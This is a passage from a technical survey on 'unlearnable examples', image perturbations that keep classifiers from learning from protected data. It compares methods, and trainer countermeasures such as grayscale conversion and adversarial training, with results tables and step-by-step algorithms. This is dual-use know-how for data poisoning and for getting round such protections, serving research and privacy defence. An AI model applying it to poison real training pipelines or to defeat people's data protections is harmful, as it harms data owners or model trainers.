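| Perturbed fraction | Clean images left | Clean-only baseline | Mixture, sample-wise noise | Mixture, class-wise noise |
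|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 94.95 | – | – |
| 20% | 40,000 | 93.75 | 94.38 | 94.24 |
| 40% | 30,000 | 92.56 | 93.10 | 92.99 |
| 60% | 20,000 | 89.77 | 91.90 | 91.10 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 84.30 | 86.85 | 87.23 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 19.93 | 16.42 |

With sample-wise noise, accuracy rises by 67 points when the perturbed fraction drops from 100% to 80%. The noise still works on the images it is applied to, since a network trained on only the 40,000 perturbed images still performs poorly. Accuracy rises because the other 10,000 images are clean, and a network trained on those alone reaches 84.30%.

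The number of clean images left and the number the task requires matter more than the fraction perturbed. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, training on only a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 gave an accuracy of 82.30%, 12 points lower than training on the whole dataset (94.56%). On ImageNet, the drop was 21 points, from 66.56% to 45.18%, although a tenth of ImageNet is more than 100,000 images. Having less data lowers accuracy even without any perturbed images, especially on the harder task.

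Newer kinds of noise show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues, who developed perturbation-induced linearization, tested eight methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 90% of the data perturbed. One method, neural tangent noise, uses a mathematical approximation of very wide networks as its surrogate. The clean-only column lists the accuracy from training on 5,000 clean images in the matching experiment. Training on all the clean data gave 91.45% accuracy.

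| Noise | 100% perturbed | 90% perturbed | Clean-only baseline at 90% | 80% perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 24.82 | 70.37 | 69.36 | 82.15 |
| Neural tangent | 30.22 | 71.49 | 70.04 | 81.13 |
| Synthetic | 23.92 | 74.30 | 71.12 | 81.62 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 23.24 | 74.86 | 70.05 | 79.80 |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | 12.87 | 76.97 | 68.78 | 82.26 |
| Autoregressive | 17.57 | 79.55 | 77.96 | 84.96 |
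| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 19.11 | 80.40 | 71.08 | 83.92 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 8.94 | 82.47 | 77.96 | 85.70 |

Self-ensemble protection gives the lowest accuracy when every image carries noise and the highest when 10% of the images are clean. Class-targeted poisons also protect the data poorly when 10% of the images are clean. Both methods add features of real objects under the wrong labels. A few thousand correctly labelled images may be enough for the network to learn to use those features, as they were when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained the last layer of such a network.

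### How much of the data's value the trainer keeps

Accuracy on the mixture combines what the network learned from the clean images with what it learned from the perturbed ones. To separate the two, we can compare what the perturbed images added with what the same images would have added without noise:

share of value kept = (mixture − clean-only) / (all clean − clean-only)

For sample-wise error-minimizing noise on 80% of CIFAR-10, this is

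(86.85 − 84.30) / (94.95 − 84.30) = 2.55 / 10.65 ≈ 24%.

The 40,000 perturbed images raised accuracy by 2.55 points, about a quarter of the 10.65 points that clean versions would have added.

Fowl and colleagues ran the same comparison with adversarial poisons. With 90% of the images perturbed, a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 mixture reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with 82.30% when trained on the clean part alone. With 50% perturbed, the mixture did slightly worse than the clean part, 92.20% against 92.48%. On ImageNet at 50%, the gap was larger, 61.20% against 62.79%. The next table gives the share of value kept, in percent. A negative share means the trainer would have done better without the perturbed images.

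| Perturbed fraction | Error-minimizing, sample-wise, CIFAR-10 | Error-minimizing, class-wise, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53 | 41 | −38 | −37 |
| 40% | 23 | 18 | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | −13 | −42 |
| 60% | 41 | 26 | – | – |
| 80% | 24 | 28 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | – | – | 25 | 12 |

The shares at 20% are unreliable because each is one small number divided by another. With 80% of CIFAR-10 already clean, adding clean versions of the remaining images would raise accuracy by only 1.20 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment and 0.66 points in Fowl and colleagues'. A test on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about a quarter of a point at this accuracy, which is enough to move the shares by 20 to 40 percentage points. The shares at 80% and 90% are more reliable because clean versions of the perturbed images would have raised accuracy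 much more.

The value of the perturbed images can also be expressed as a number of clean images. In the table by Huang and colleagues, 86.85% lies a little less than halfway between the baselines for 10,000 and 20,000 clean images, and linear interpolation gives about 14,700. The 40,000 perturbed images were therefore worth at most about 4,700 clean ones, and probably fewer, because accuracy rises fastest when the first images are added. By this measure, the trainer kept at most 12% of the value the images would have had without the perturbation.

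Liu and colleagues compared the benefit of adding images perturbed by perturbation-induced linearization with that of adding clean images. Adding 45,000 perturbed images to 5,000 clean ones helped less than adding another 5,000 clean ones. When 10% to 80% of the dataset was clean, the perturbed remainder never helped more than 10,000 additional clean images would have.

### Help and harm

Comparing a network trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images with a baseline trained on the clean images alone shows whether the perturbed images helped the trainer or spoiled what the network learned from the clean ones. Without that baseline, high accuracy on the mixture doesn't show that the noise failed, though it is often taken as proof. If the two networks score the same, the trainer gained nothing from the perturbed images, which is enough for a protector who only wants to keep their data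 out of the model. Ruining the model would require a score far below the baseline.

By this test, the usual methods are fairly good at making the perturbed images useless to the trainer, but they fail to push accuracy below what the clean images alone would give. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that its method came closest to this clean-only baseline at most perturbed fractions. The method in *When Priors Backfire* (2026) lowered accuracy slightly below the baseline when 10%, 20% or 30% of the images were perturbed, but at higher fractions the perturbed images still helped the trainer a little.

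Small differences in either direction mean little without repeated runs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, one network trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 81.87% accuracy, while another trained on a clean 40% reached 85.78%. Their baselines for 5,000 clean images range from 68.78% to 77.96%. A score one or two points below the baseline in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the perturbed data did harm. Fowl and colleagues report uncertainties below 0.1 points for CIFAR-10, so the 0.28-point loss they found when half the data was perturbed is probably real, but it is too small to matter to most trainers.

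Even when adding perturbed images to the clean ones barely changes accuracy, it makes the network easier to fool. With error-minimizing noise on 90% of the images, training on the whole mixture gave nearly the same accuracy as training on only its clean part, but a one-step adversarial attack of size 1/255 cut accuracy to 17.46% for the mixture and 48.49% for the clean part.

### The gradient-orthogonality theorem

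Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why the network still learns from the clean images. Let r be the perturbed fraction, L_c the average loss on the clean training images and L_u the average loss on the perturbed ones. The trainer minimizes the average over the whole mixture:

L = r · L_u + (1 − r) · L_c

The gradient of this loss is the same weighted average of the two separate gradients, g_u for the perturbed images and g_c for the clean ones:

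g = r · g_u + (1 − r) · g_c

One training step with learning rate α changes the parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ − α · g.

If the step is short enough, the clean loss changes by its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

L_c(θ′) − L_c(θ) ≈ g_c · (θ′ − θ) = −α [ r (g_c · g_u) + (1 − r) ‖g_c‖² ]

The expression in square brackets has one term for each part of the data. The clean images always lower their own loss. The perturbed images lower it too if their gradient points in a similar direction, and raise it if their gradient points the opposite way. Liu and colleagues assume that the two gradients are perpendicular throughout training, so that g_c · g_u = 0. This leaves

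L_c(θ′) − L_c(θ) ≈ −α (1 − r) ‖g_c‖².

When only some of the training images are perturbed, the loss on clean images falls as if the trainer had used only the clean images with a lower learning rate. With 80% of the images perturbed, one step lowers this loss by a fifth as much as a step on clean images alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbed images neither help nor hinder learning from the clean ones, and that accuracy collapses near 100% perturbation only because too few clean images remain.

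The algebra is correct, but it applies only to a single short step. A step along g_u moves the network to different parameters, where the next clean gradient may differ. The curvature of the loss, which the approximation leaves out, also matters for longer steps. Over thousands of steps, these effects could produce a quite different network, even if the gradients were perpendicular at every step.

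The theorem also concerns the loss on clean training images, whereas the trainer cares about new images. A large network can fit 5,000 clean images almost perfectly with or without 45,000 perturbed ones in the training set, and the two resulting networks may still differ in test accuracy. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, when class-targeted poisons perturbed 90% of the images, test accuracy was 9 points higher than when training on the clean images alone. If the perturbed images had no influence, this gain would have to come from chance or from differences in training.

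The evidence for the assumption compares clean images with their own perturbed copies, in networks trained only on perturbed data. The theorem, however, needs the assumption to hold for the gradients of two separate sets of images, in a network trained on both. A network also trained on clean images learns other features, so its gradients could behave differently.

Even in that case, the gradients were not perpendicular at the start. The table shows their average cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular gradients.

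| Noise | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 0.649 | −0.117 | 0.234 | 0.040 | −0.001 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 0.694 | 0.997 | −0.193 | 0.348 | 0.006 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.395 | −0.017 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 0.630 | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.330 | −0.047 |
| Autoregressive | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.341 | −0.039 |
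| Perturbation-induced linearization | 0.634 | 0.561 | 0.030 | 0.054 | −0.082 |

For several methods, the similarity is close to 1 in the first epochs, so a step on perturbed images is almost the same as a step on clean ones. These early steps may be how the perturbed images help the trainer, since a network learns many of its basic features early. By the tenth epoch, the similarity is within 0.1 of zero for all eight methods.

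However, a similarity within 0.1 of zero is not necessarily negligible. Suppose 90% of the images are perturbed, and the gradients from the perturbed and clean images have equal length. At a similarity of −0.11, the harm from the perturbed images would cancel the progress from the clean ones, because 0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 ≈ 0. The −0.082 measured for perturbation-induced linearization would cut progress by about three quarters, yet networks trained on such mixtures learn the clean images well.

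The lengths of the gradients probably explain this. A network soon fits the perturbed images with a loss near zero, and its gradient on them becomes very short. The dot product g_c · g_u is then small whatever the angle between the gradients, but cosine similarity doesn't show this because it ignores length. Under this explanation the gradients don't have to be perpendicular. It also agrees with the original idea behind error-minimizing noise, that images with almost no loss barely affect training. Measuring both the lengths and the angles in a network trained on a mixture would show which factor matters more.

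### Covering every example of one class

A protector who controls only a small part of the data can still keep a network from learning a class if that part contains every example of the class. Huang and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to all 5,000 bird images in the CIFAR-10 training set and left the other nine classes clean. A ResNet-18 trained on this data misclassified almost all clean test images of birds when the noise was class-wise, and somewhat fewer when it was sample-wise.

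The bird class makes up 10% of the dataset. Adding noise to a random 10% of all images instead has hardly any effect, because the network still trains on about 4,500 clean birds. Liu and colleagues measured 92.70% accuracy in this case with error-minimizing noise. When every bird image carries noise, the network has no clean birds to learn from, and clean images of other classes, such as cats and trucks, cannot replace them.

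The network labels birds as other animals or objects, but it rarely labels anything else as a bird. It has learned to recognize birds by the noise, which no clean test image has. It therefore assigns a clean image of a bird to whichever other class the image resembles most, and the other classes lose little accuracy. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with perturbation-induced linearization, where the network's predictions for birds were uncertain and almost random. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports the same asymmetry for birds alone and for several protected classes at once.

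The protector does not need the trainer's dataset to make the noise. Huang and colleagues made sample-wise noise for the ship class using CIFAR-10, then added the perturbed ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The network reached about 60% accuracy on clean ships early in training, but could not recognize them by the end. They suspect the early accuracy came from features that ships share with other classes in CIFAR-100. A trainer who stopped early could have kept some of that accuracy. In another test, they made class-wise noise on ImageNet and applied it to four CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cars, ships and trucks. All four became unlearnable, and the other six were unaffected.

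Perturbing every image in a class is hard. If friends post clean photographs of a person under that person's name, or the trainer has an older copy of the person's account, the class will contain clean examples. Results from perturbing a random fraction of the data suggest that the network would then learn from the clean examples and learn little from the perturbed ones. In a class with few images, a few clean ones could make a large difference.

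### Protecting faces in a large dataset

Face recognition is the most natural use of single-class protection, because each person is a class. Huang and colleagues tested it on WebFace, a dataset with 10,575 identities. They perturbed all the training images of 50 randomly chosen people, less than 0.5% of the identities, and left everyone else's images clean.

They made the noise with a ResNet-18 surrogate and photographs of 100 people from CelebA, a different face dataset, to imitate a user who has a small collection of faces but no access to the trainer's data. They then trained an Inception-ResNet, a larger network with a different architecture, and tested it on clean photographs held back from each person. It identified the 50 protected people in 16% of cases and everyone else in 86%.

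Fowl and colleagues repeated the test with class-targeted adversarial poisons at the same budget of 8/255 and reduced recognition of the protected people to 8%. The two results are not quite comparable, because Fowl and colleagues used a surrogate already trained on WebFace, while Huang and colleagues made their noise from other people's faces. An individual user is unlikely to have a model trained on the collector's dataset, though a social media company could train a similar model.

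Both figures are for a system that chooses a name from the list of people in its training set. A face verification system instead decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing the features that the network extracts from each. It can do this for people who were never in the training set, so it can still match photographs of a person who was made unlearnable as a class.

Huang and colleagues tested verification on 6,000 pairs of clean photographs, half of which showed the same person twice. The network trained with 50 protected people still verified those people well, but less well than the others. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a pair showing the same person scores higher than a pair showing different people, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Perturbing the entire WebFace training set lowered the AUC on a separate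 set of faces from 0.9975 with clean training to 0.5321.

The noise can stop a network from learning to compare faces, but only if it covers nearly all the faces in the training data. Huang and colleagues point out that 2,622 clean identities, about a quarter of WebFace, are enough to train a good feature extractor. This considerably limits the protection for someone who perturbs only their own photographs, because a company can train its feature extractor on other people and then compare a new photograph with any picture it has of that person.

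### Parameter matching

Two recent methods are meant to make the trainer's network generalize poorly even when much of the data is clean. Yu and Sakuma (2025) propose the first in *Beyond Full Poisoning*. They argue that the usual two-level problem has conflicting goals when clean and perturbed data are mixed, because the trainer lowers the loss on clean images while the protector tries to raise it on other clean images of the same kind. Their method instead gives the protector a fixed target, a "destination model" that performs badly. The perturbations are meant to steer the trainer's network toward similar parameters.

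The protector needs some extra clean images to stand in for the trainer's clean data. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of the protector's images and a batch of the extra clean images.
2. Train a surrogate for one step on both batches, with the current perturbations added to the protector's images and all labels correct.
3. Train the destination model for one step on the same images without perturbations, but give the protector's images random wrong labels.
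4. Adjust the perturbations with several PGD steps so that the surrogate's new parameters move closer to those of the destination model.

The distance in step 4 is the squared difference between the two models' parameters, divided by the squared length of the destination model's latest step. Without this division, the distance would have less and less influence late in training, when the parameters change slowly. A correctly labelled image with the right perturbation should change the network's parameters in the same direction as a mislabelled one.

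Yu and Sakuma used a small three-layer network as the surrogate and averaged ten runs. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the protector does not know the trainer's clean images.

| Budget | 20% perturbed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

Parameter matching needs a budget of 25/255 to have a large effect, which is about three times the usual limit and a tenth of the colour range. At 8/255 it does little. A larger budget alone is not enough. With 80% of the images perturbed at 25/255, accuracy was still 90.9% for error-minimizing noise and 87.2% for class-targeted poisons. Parameter matching also worked on other datasets, where perturbing 80% of the images reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 36.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 62.1% to 37.3% on an ImageNet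 subset.

These drops overstate the harm, because Yu and Sakuma compare every mixture with a single "clean only" figure, about 94% for CIFAR-10. Accuracy from the clean part alone would fall as that part shrinks from 80% to 20% of the data, so this figure is probably for the full dataset. In a variant where the protector knows the trainer's clean images, accuracy at 80% perturbed was 57.8%. In the other papers, networks trained on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the same number as in that mixture, reached between 79% and 88%. The real harm would then be 21 to 30 points rather than 36, still far more than ordinary noise causes.

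In one comparison, Yu and Sakuma report a puzzling 93.8% accuracy with robust error-minimizing noise on 80% of the images. That is almost as high as with fully clean data, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 79.80% at the usual budget. Without a clean-only baseline for each fraction, it is hard to tell how much of such differences comes from the noise and how much from the way Yu and Sakuma divided and trained on the data.

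The method assumes that the extra clean images follow the same distribution as the trainer's. It also needs at least 40% of the training data, which rules out an individual but not a large platform. A trainer who knows about the method can train a separate network on each data source and test each one. A network trained only on a fully perturbed source has very low accuracy, and Yu and Sakuma found that this check identified the poisoned source every time. The trainer can then drop that source and return to the clean-only baseline.

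### Raising the Bayes error

The other method, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, works within the usual 8/255. It is based on the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data:

Bayes error = average over x of [ 1 − max over c of p(c | x) ]

Here p(c | x) is the probability that an image x belongs to class c. If images like x are airplanes 70% of the time and birds 30% of the time, even the best classifier gets them wrong 30% of the time.

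Since the true probabilities are unknown, Zhang and colleagues estimate them from neighbouring images. Each image receives a weighted vote from all the others, where the weight s is higher for more similar images:

p̂(c | xᵢ) = (sum of s(xⱼ, xᵢ) over other images of class c) / (sum of s(xⱼ, xᵢ) over all other images)

The method then uses gradient steps to change the images so that the estimated Bayes error rises, clipping each change to the budget. This moves images of different classes closer together. Raw pixel values are a poor measure of similarity between photographs, so the method compares the features that a ResNet-18 computes. The protector therefore needs a feature extractor and has no guarantee that the classes will overlap similarly in the trainer's network. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

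When the method added noise to half of CIFAR-10, the trained network reached 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% when trained on the clean half alone. Error-minimizing noise on the same share of images raised accuracy to 92.51%. When the method added noise to every image, accuracy was 28.12%. This is weaker protection than error-minimizing noise gives in that setting, where existing methods work best. The method also reduced accuracy at other mixing ratios and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

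The word "provably" in the title applies only to the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed training set, which the proof shows does not fall if the steps are small enough. A corollary extends this result to sets in which some images must stay clean. The proof sets no upper limit on clean test accuracy, because the Bayes error of the clean test images has not changed and a classifier trained on confusing data can still do well on clear data, just as a network can learn from a training set with some wrong labels. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

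In those experiments, perturbing half the images at 8/255 caused a loss of 21 points, far more than any of the eight methods tested by Liu and colleagues caused. Parameter matching achieved nothing comparable at that budget. The results for both exceptions come from the groups that developed them, and Liu and colleagues included neither in their comparison. An independent test should give the clean-only baseline at every fraction, use several random splits and train networks other than a ResNet-18 on the mixtures. Zhang and colleagues tried four other architectures, but only with every image perturbed.

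The check that detects parameter matching would probably work here too, since a network trained only on the perturbed images reaches just 28.12% accuracy. A trainer who tracks where the images came from could drop that source and get back to 91.16%. Identifying the source would be harder if the perturbed images came from thousands of users, each with too few to train and test a network on.

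## Other architectures and supervised training recipes

The protector usually generates the noise with a single ResNet-18, but a trainer who has no clean images can still choose a different network or training method. Switching to another convolutional network usually improves accuracy only slightly if the trainer starts from random weights and uses the labels. Changing how the images are processed during training can restore most of the accuracy.

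### Transfer between convolutional networks

Gong, Wang and colleagues (*ARMOR*, 2025) trained five networks, including a wide ResNet (which has many more channels per layer than an ordinary ResNet), on perturbed versions of CIFAR-10. They trained each network both without augmentation and with DeepAA, a learned mixture of distortions such as shears, rotations and colour changes. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

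| Network | Clean images | Error-minimizing | Error-minimizing, DeepAA | Class-targeted | Class-targeted, DeepAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.66 | 25.59 | 62.69 | 34.70 | 50.02 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.09 | 25.08 | 56.05 | 20.74 | 40.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.38 | 19.19 | 51.01 | 18.82 | 38.95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.89 | 21.70 | 57.32 | 18.43 | 39.04 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.52 | 21.38 | 66.14 | 18.77 | 42.30 |

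Without augmentation, error-minimizing noise kept the accuracy of all five networks between 19% and 26%. DeepAA raised the accuracy of each by at least 30 points. The choice of network mattered more with class-targeted poisons. Switching from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-16 raised accuracy by 14 points, while DeepAA raised it by 15 to 24 points.

The protector benefits from a surrogate with the same architecture as the network trained on the data, but doesn't need one. Gong and colleagues generated noise by their own method with four surrogates and trained a ResNet-18 on each resulting dataset. Accuracy was 12.85% when the surrogate was a ResNet-18 and 23% to 27% when it was a VGG-16, ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121.

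Test accuracy can vary much more between separately made sets of poisons than between networks. On CIFAR-100, all five networks trained on Gong and colleagues' class-targeted poisons reached between 62% and 69%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) reports 13.75% for a ResNet-18 trained on poisons of the same type. A protector therefore has to test the noise they have made, even if the method has good published results.

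A perturbation computed on one network is harder to transfer to a second network that has already been trained. The second network's features are fixed, so the perturbation fools it only if both networks respond to the same features. A network trained on the perturbed data can develop features that detect the noise, as the second classifier did in the linear example of error-minimizing noise. This explains why some poisons in the tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues protected the data well even though they rarely fooled networks trained on clean images.

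Perturbation-induced linearization is an extreme case because its surrogate is linear and has no convolutional layers. Liu and colleagues tested its noise on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. All five had accuracies between 12% and 21% on CIFAR-10 and below 4% on the ImageNet subset. The noise was least effective against MobileNet-V2 on SVHN, where accuracy was 28.48%.

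### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, 2026) made noise with convolutional ResNet-18 surrogates and tested it on four transformers. Two small ones reached 13.32% and 13.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and two larger ones reached 2.37% and 2.53% on 100 ImageNet classes.

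These figures suggest that noise from a convolutional surrogate also works on transformers, but the table has no clean-image baseline for them. The main text doesn't specify whether the transformers started from random weights. Transformers trained from scratch on small datasets tend to do poorly even with clean images, so the noise may account for less of their poor performance than the figures suggest. The result covers only one kind of noise, and autoregressive noise would be a harder test because a small convolutional filter detects it easily and a transformer has no such filters built in.

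### The optimizer and training schedule

There is little evidence on how the optimizer affects protection. Liu and colleagues, Gong and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. Adam would be worth testing because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A small gradient therefore doesn't always produce a small step, so images with a low loss could keep changing the network.

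Other details of training change the network's accuracy, but it stays low. For a ResNet-18 trained on data with error-minimizing noise, Fu et al. measured 13.20% accuracy, Wang et al. measured 18.26%, and Liu et al. and Gong et al. each measured about 25%.

### Grayscale and other augmentations

Liu and colleagues added augmentations to the usual random flips and crops. Channel shuffling randomly reorders the red, green and blue values. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

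| Training images | Flips and crops | Grayscale | Channel shuffling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45 | 88.84 | 91.99 | 93.87 |
| Error-minimizing | 24.82 | 89.15 | 57.64 | 48.26 |
| Synthetic | 23.92 | 82.79 | 73.04 | 26.41 |
| Neural tangent | 30.22 | 70.55 | 56.21 | 17.34 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 23.24 | 69.35 | 64.37 | 24.91 |
| Autoregressive | 17.57 | 38.38 | 14.25 | 15.87 |
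| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 19.11 | 19.38 | 13.56 | 20.30 |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | 12.87 | 17.01 | 10.88 | 11.05 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 8.94 | 9.61 | 9.80 | 10.48 |

Converting the images to grayscale undoes error-minimizing noise, and the network does as well as one trained on clean grayscale images. The conversion has almost no effect on class-targeted poisons. Its effect depends on whether the noise changes colour or brightness.

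A common conversion replaces the three colour values of each pixel with one:

gray = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue

Suppose the noise for a class raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4. The gray value changes by 0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4 ≈ 0.04, so the pattern disappears. If the noise raises all three colours by 8, the gray value also rises by 8 and the pattern survives at full strength.

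Wang and colleagues compared two sets of noise that pushed images toward the same wrong labels. They made one with class-targeted PGD, which changes each pixel individually, and the other by shifting the red, green and blue values of the whole image by fixed amounts for each class. After grayscale conversion, a ResNet-18 reached 18.68% accuracy with the pixel-by-pixel noise and 70.93% with the colour shifts.

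Wang and colleagues explain this by frequency, meaning how quickly the noise varies across the image. They say grayscale conversion removes slowly varying noise and leaves fine detail. But the conversion treats every pixel separately, so frequency can't be the direct cause. For example, a uniform change in brightness survives the conversion even though it doesn't vary across the image. Slowly varying noise is probably vulnerable only when it consists mainly of colour differences.

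The two kinds of noise probably differ because of the surrogate networks used to generate them. Class-targeted poisons come from a network that already recognizes objects, partly by edges and textures that appear in all three colour channels. Error-minimizing noise starts from a nearly untrained network, which may pick up simpler cues such as a tint. The channel-shuffling results support this explanation, because shuffling the channels changes a tint but leaves edges in place.

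### Augmentations chosen to raise the loss

A trainer who doesn't know what kind of noise the images carry can use the training loss as a guide. If a distorted image still has a very low loss, the noise has probably survived the distortion. A method called UEraser makes several randomly distorted copies of each image and trains only on the copy with the highest loss. Its distortions are channel shuffling, cloud-like random patterns and a random choice from a list of standard augmentations.

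Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tested UEraser for 200 epochs, using the highest-loss augmented copy of each image for the first 50 and a single random copy after that. A ResNet-18 reached 83.88% accuracy when trained on images with error-minimizing noise, and between 88% and 91% with five other kinds of noise, including self-ensemble protection and class-targeted poisons. It reached 91.93% when trained on clean images.

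Dang and colleagues also tried to learn the best distortions from a list of up to 18. They trained a surrogate on images with error-minimizing noise and used gradients to find the distortions that raised its loss most. The learned distortions gave 80.00% accuracy on error-minimizing noise, compared with 77.29% for distortions drawn at random from the same list. On autoregressive noise, the learned distortions gave 22.10% and the random ones 48.01%. The learned distortions were too specific to one kind of noise, while the fixed set in UEraser worked on all six kinds.

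Wang and colleagues found adversarial augmentation much less effective. It restored accuracy to 82.08% on error-minimizing noise, but only to 45.83% on autoregressive noise and 22.79% on self-ensemble protection. Their standard schedule was 80 epochs instead of 200, which may explain part of the gap. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points for one-pixel changes. Someone protecting data should therefore not rely on the lower figures.

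### Why adversarial training recovers the data

If the protector changed no colour value by more than 8 steps, the clean image lies within 8 steps of the released one. Adversarial training works because making the network accurate on every image within that distance also makes it accurate on the clean original, even though the trainer doesn't know which image that is.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* turns this into a bound. Let x be the clean image, x′ = x + δ the released one and ρ the radius of the trainer's adversarial training. If no value in δ exceeds ρ in either direction, then x is among the images over which the maximum below runs:

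L(f(x; θ), y) ≤ max over a of L(f(x′ + a; θ), y), with no value in a larger than ρ in either direction

Averaging over the dataset gives the theorem in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that the adversarial loss on the perturbed data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean data. Adversarial training lowers this bound.

For example, the noise may raise a red value from 120 to 128. A radius of 8 covers everything from 120 to 136, including the original. A radius of 4 covers only 124 to 132, so the guarantee no longer holds. A radius of 16 keeps the guarantee but loosens it, and the network must become insensitive to larger changes, which lowers its accuracy. The theorem concerns the original training images, so the network still has to generalize from them to new ones. In practice, PGD also finds only an approximate maximum.

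The same paper shows what the network learns in its two-class model with one strong cue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong cue averages 1, each weak cue averages m, and both the protector and the trainer's adversary can change a cue by 2m. Noise that strengthens the weak cues raises them to 3m, but the adversary can push them back to m, so the best robust linear classifier gives them about the same weight as it would on clean data. Noise that reverses the weak cues moves them to −m. The adversary can then push them past zero, which makes them useless, so the classifier relies on the strong cue alone.

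Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training with seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent for four radii.

| Training images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.31 | 86.41 | 80.59 | 60.15 |
| Error-minimizing | 87.04 | 85.91 | 80.21 | 62.53 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 80.56 | 83.93 | 77.77 | 60.01 |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | 78.15 | 83.36 | 79.25 | 58.23 |
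| Self-ensemble protection | 80.63 | 74.34 | 72.17 | 63.22 |
| Autoregressive | 71.07 | 73.11 | 71.72 | 64.29 |

A radius of 2/255 already restores most of the accuracy, although the theorem gives no guarantee at that radius. Each training step needs about eight gradients instead of one. At 8/255, the network is also 11 points less accurate than one trained normally on clean images. Liu and colleagues call these drawbacks a practical victory for the protector. The victory is modest, because a trainer who cares enough about the data can do the extra computation and may need only a smaller radius.

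### Robust error-minimizing noise

Ordinary error-minimizing noise lowers the loss of the released image, but the loss can still be high a short distance away. Adversarial training finds those nearby points, and the network learns from them. Fu and colleagues therefore look for noise that keeps the loss low throughout the neighbourhood:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ min over δ of max over a of L(f(x + δ + a; θ), y) ]

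The protector's noise δ has a limit of ρᵤ, and the simulated adversary's change a has a limit of ρₐ. The innermost maximum finds the worst nearby image, the middle minimum chooses noise that keeps even this image's loss low, and the outer minimum trains the surrogate. The procedure repeats the following steps for one batch of images after another:

1. Add the current noise to the images and apply several random augmentations.
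2. For each augmented version, use PGD with the plus sign to find the change a that raises the loss most.
3. Hold those changes fixed, average the gradients of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ one step in the direction that lowers the loss. Clip it to ρᵤ.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several times.
5. Apply a new augmentation, find the worst change again, and train the surrogate for one step on the result.

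When the surrogate is ready, the protector uses it to compute the final noise for every image.

The augmentations in step 1 are essential. At a trainer's radius of 2/255, robust noise made for that radius limited a ResNet-18 to 25.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Fu and colleagues left out the augmentations, it reached 91.69%.

The protector's limit, ρᵤ, also has to be larger than the adversary's, ρₐ. Otherwise the adversary can choose a = −δ, which cancels the noise and restores the clean image. The worst loss in the neighbourhood is then at least the clean image's loss, whatever noise the protector chooses. Adversarial training works against unlearnable noise for the same reason.

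### The stable variant

The robust method is slow because it runs an inner attack for every update of the noise. In *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2024), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested which of the method's two uses of the adversary matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version with a radius of 4/255.

| Changes used when updating the noise | Changes used when training the surrogate | Hours to make | Clean test accuracy, % |
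|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 22 | 46.72 |
| Adversarial | None | 15 | 88.28 |
| None | Adversarial | 6 | 37.90 |
| Random | Adversarial | 6 | 30.26 |

The protection comes from the adversarially trained surrogate. Using the adversary to update the noise weakens the protection, perhaps because the noise adapts too closely to one kind of change. The stable method replaces the adversarial changes with random ones of up to the same size, which cuts the time by almost three quarters.

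The next table gives each method's clean test accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at different values of the trainer's radius. All noise is limited to 8/255.

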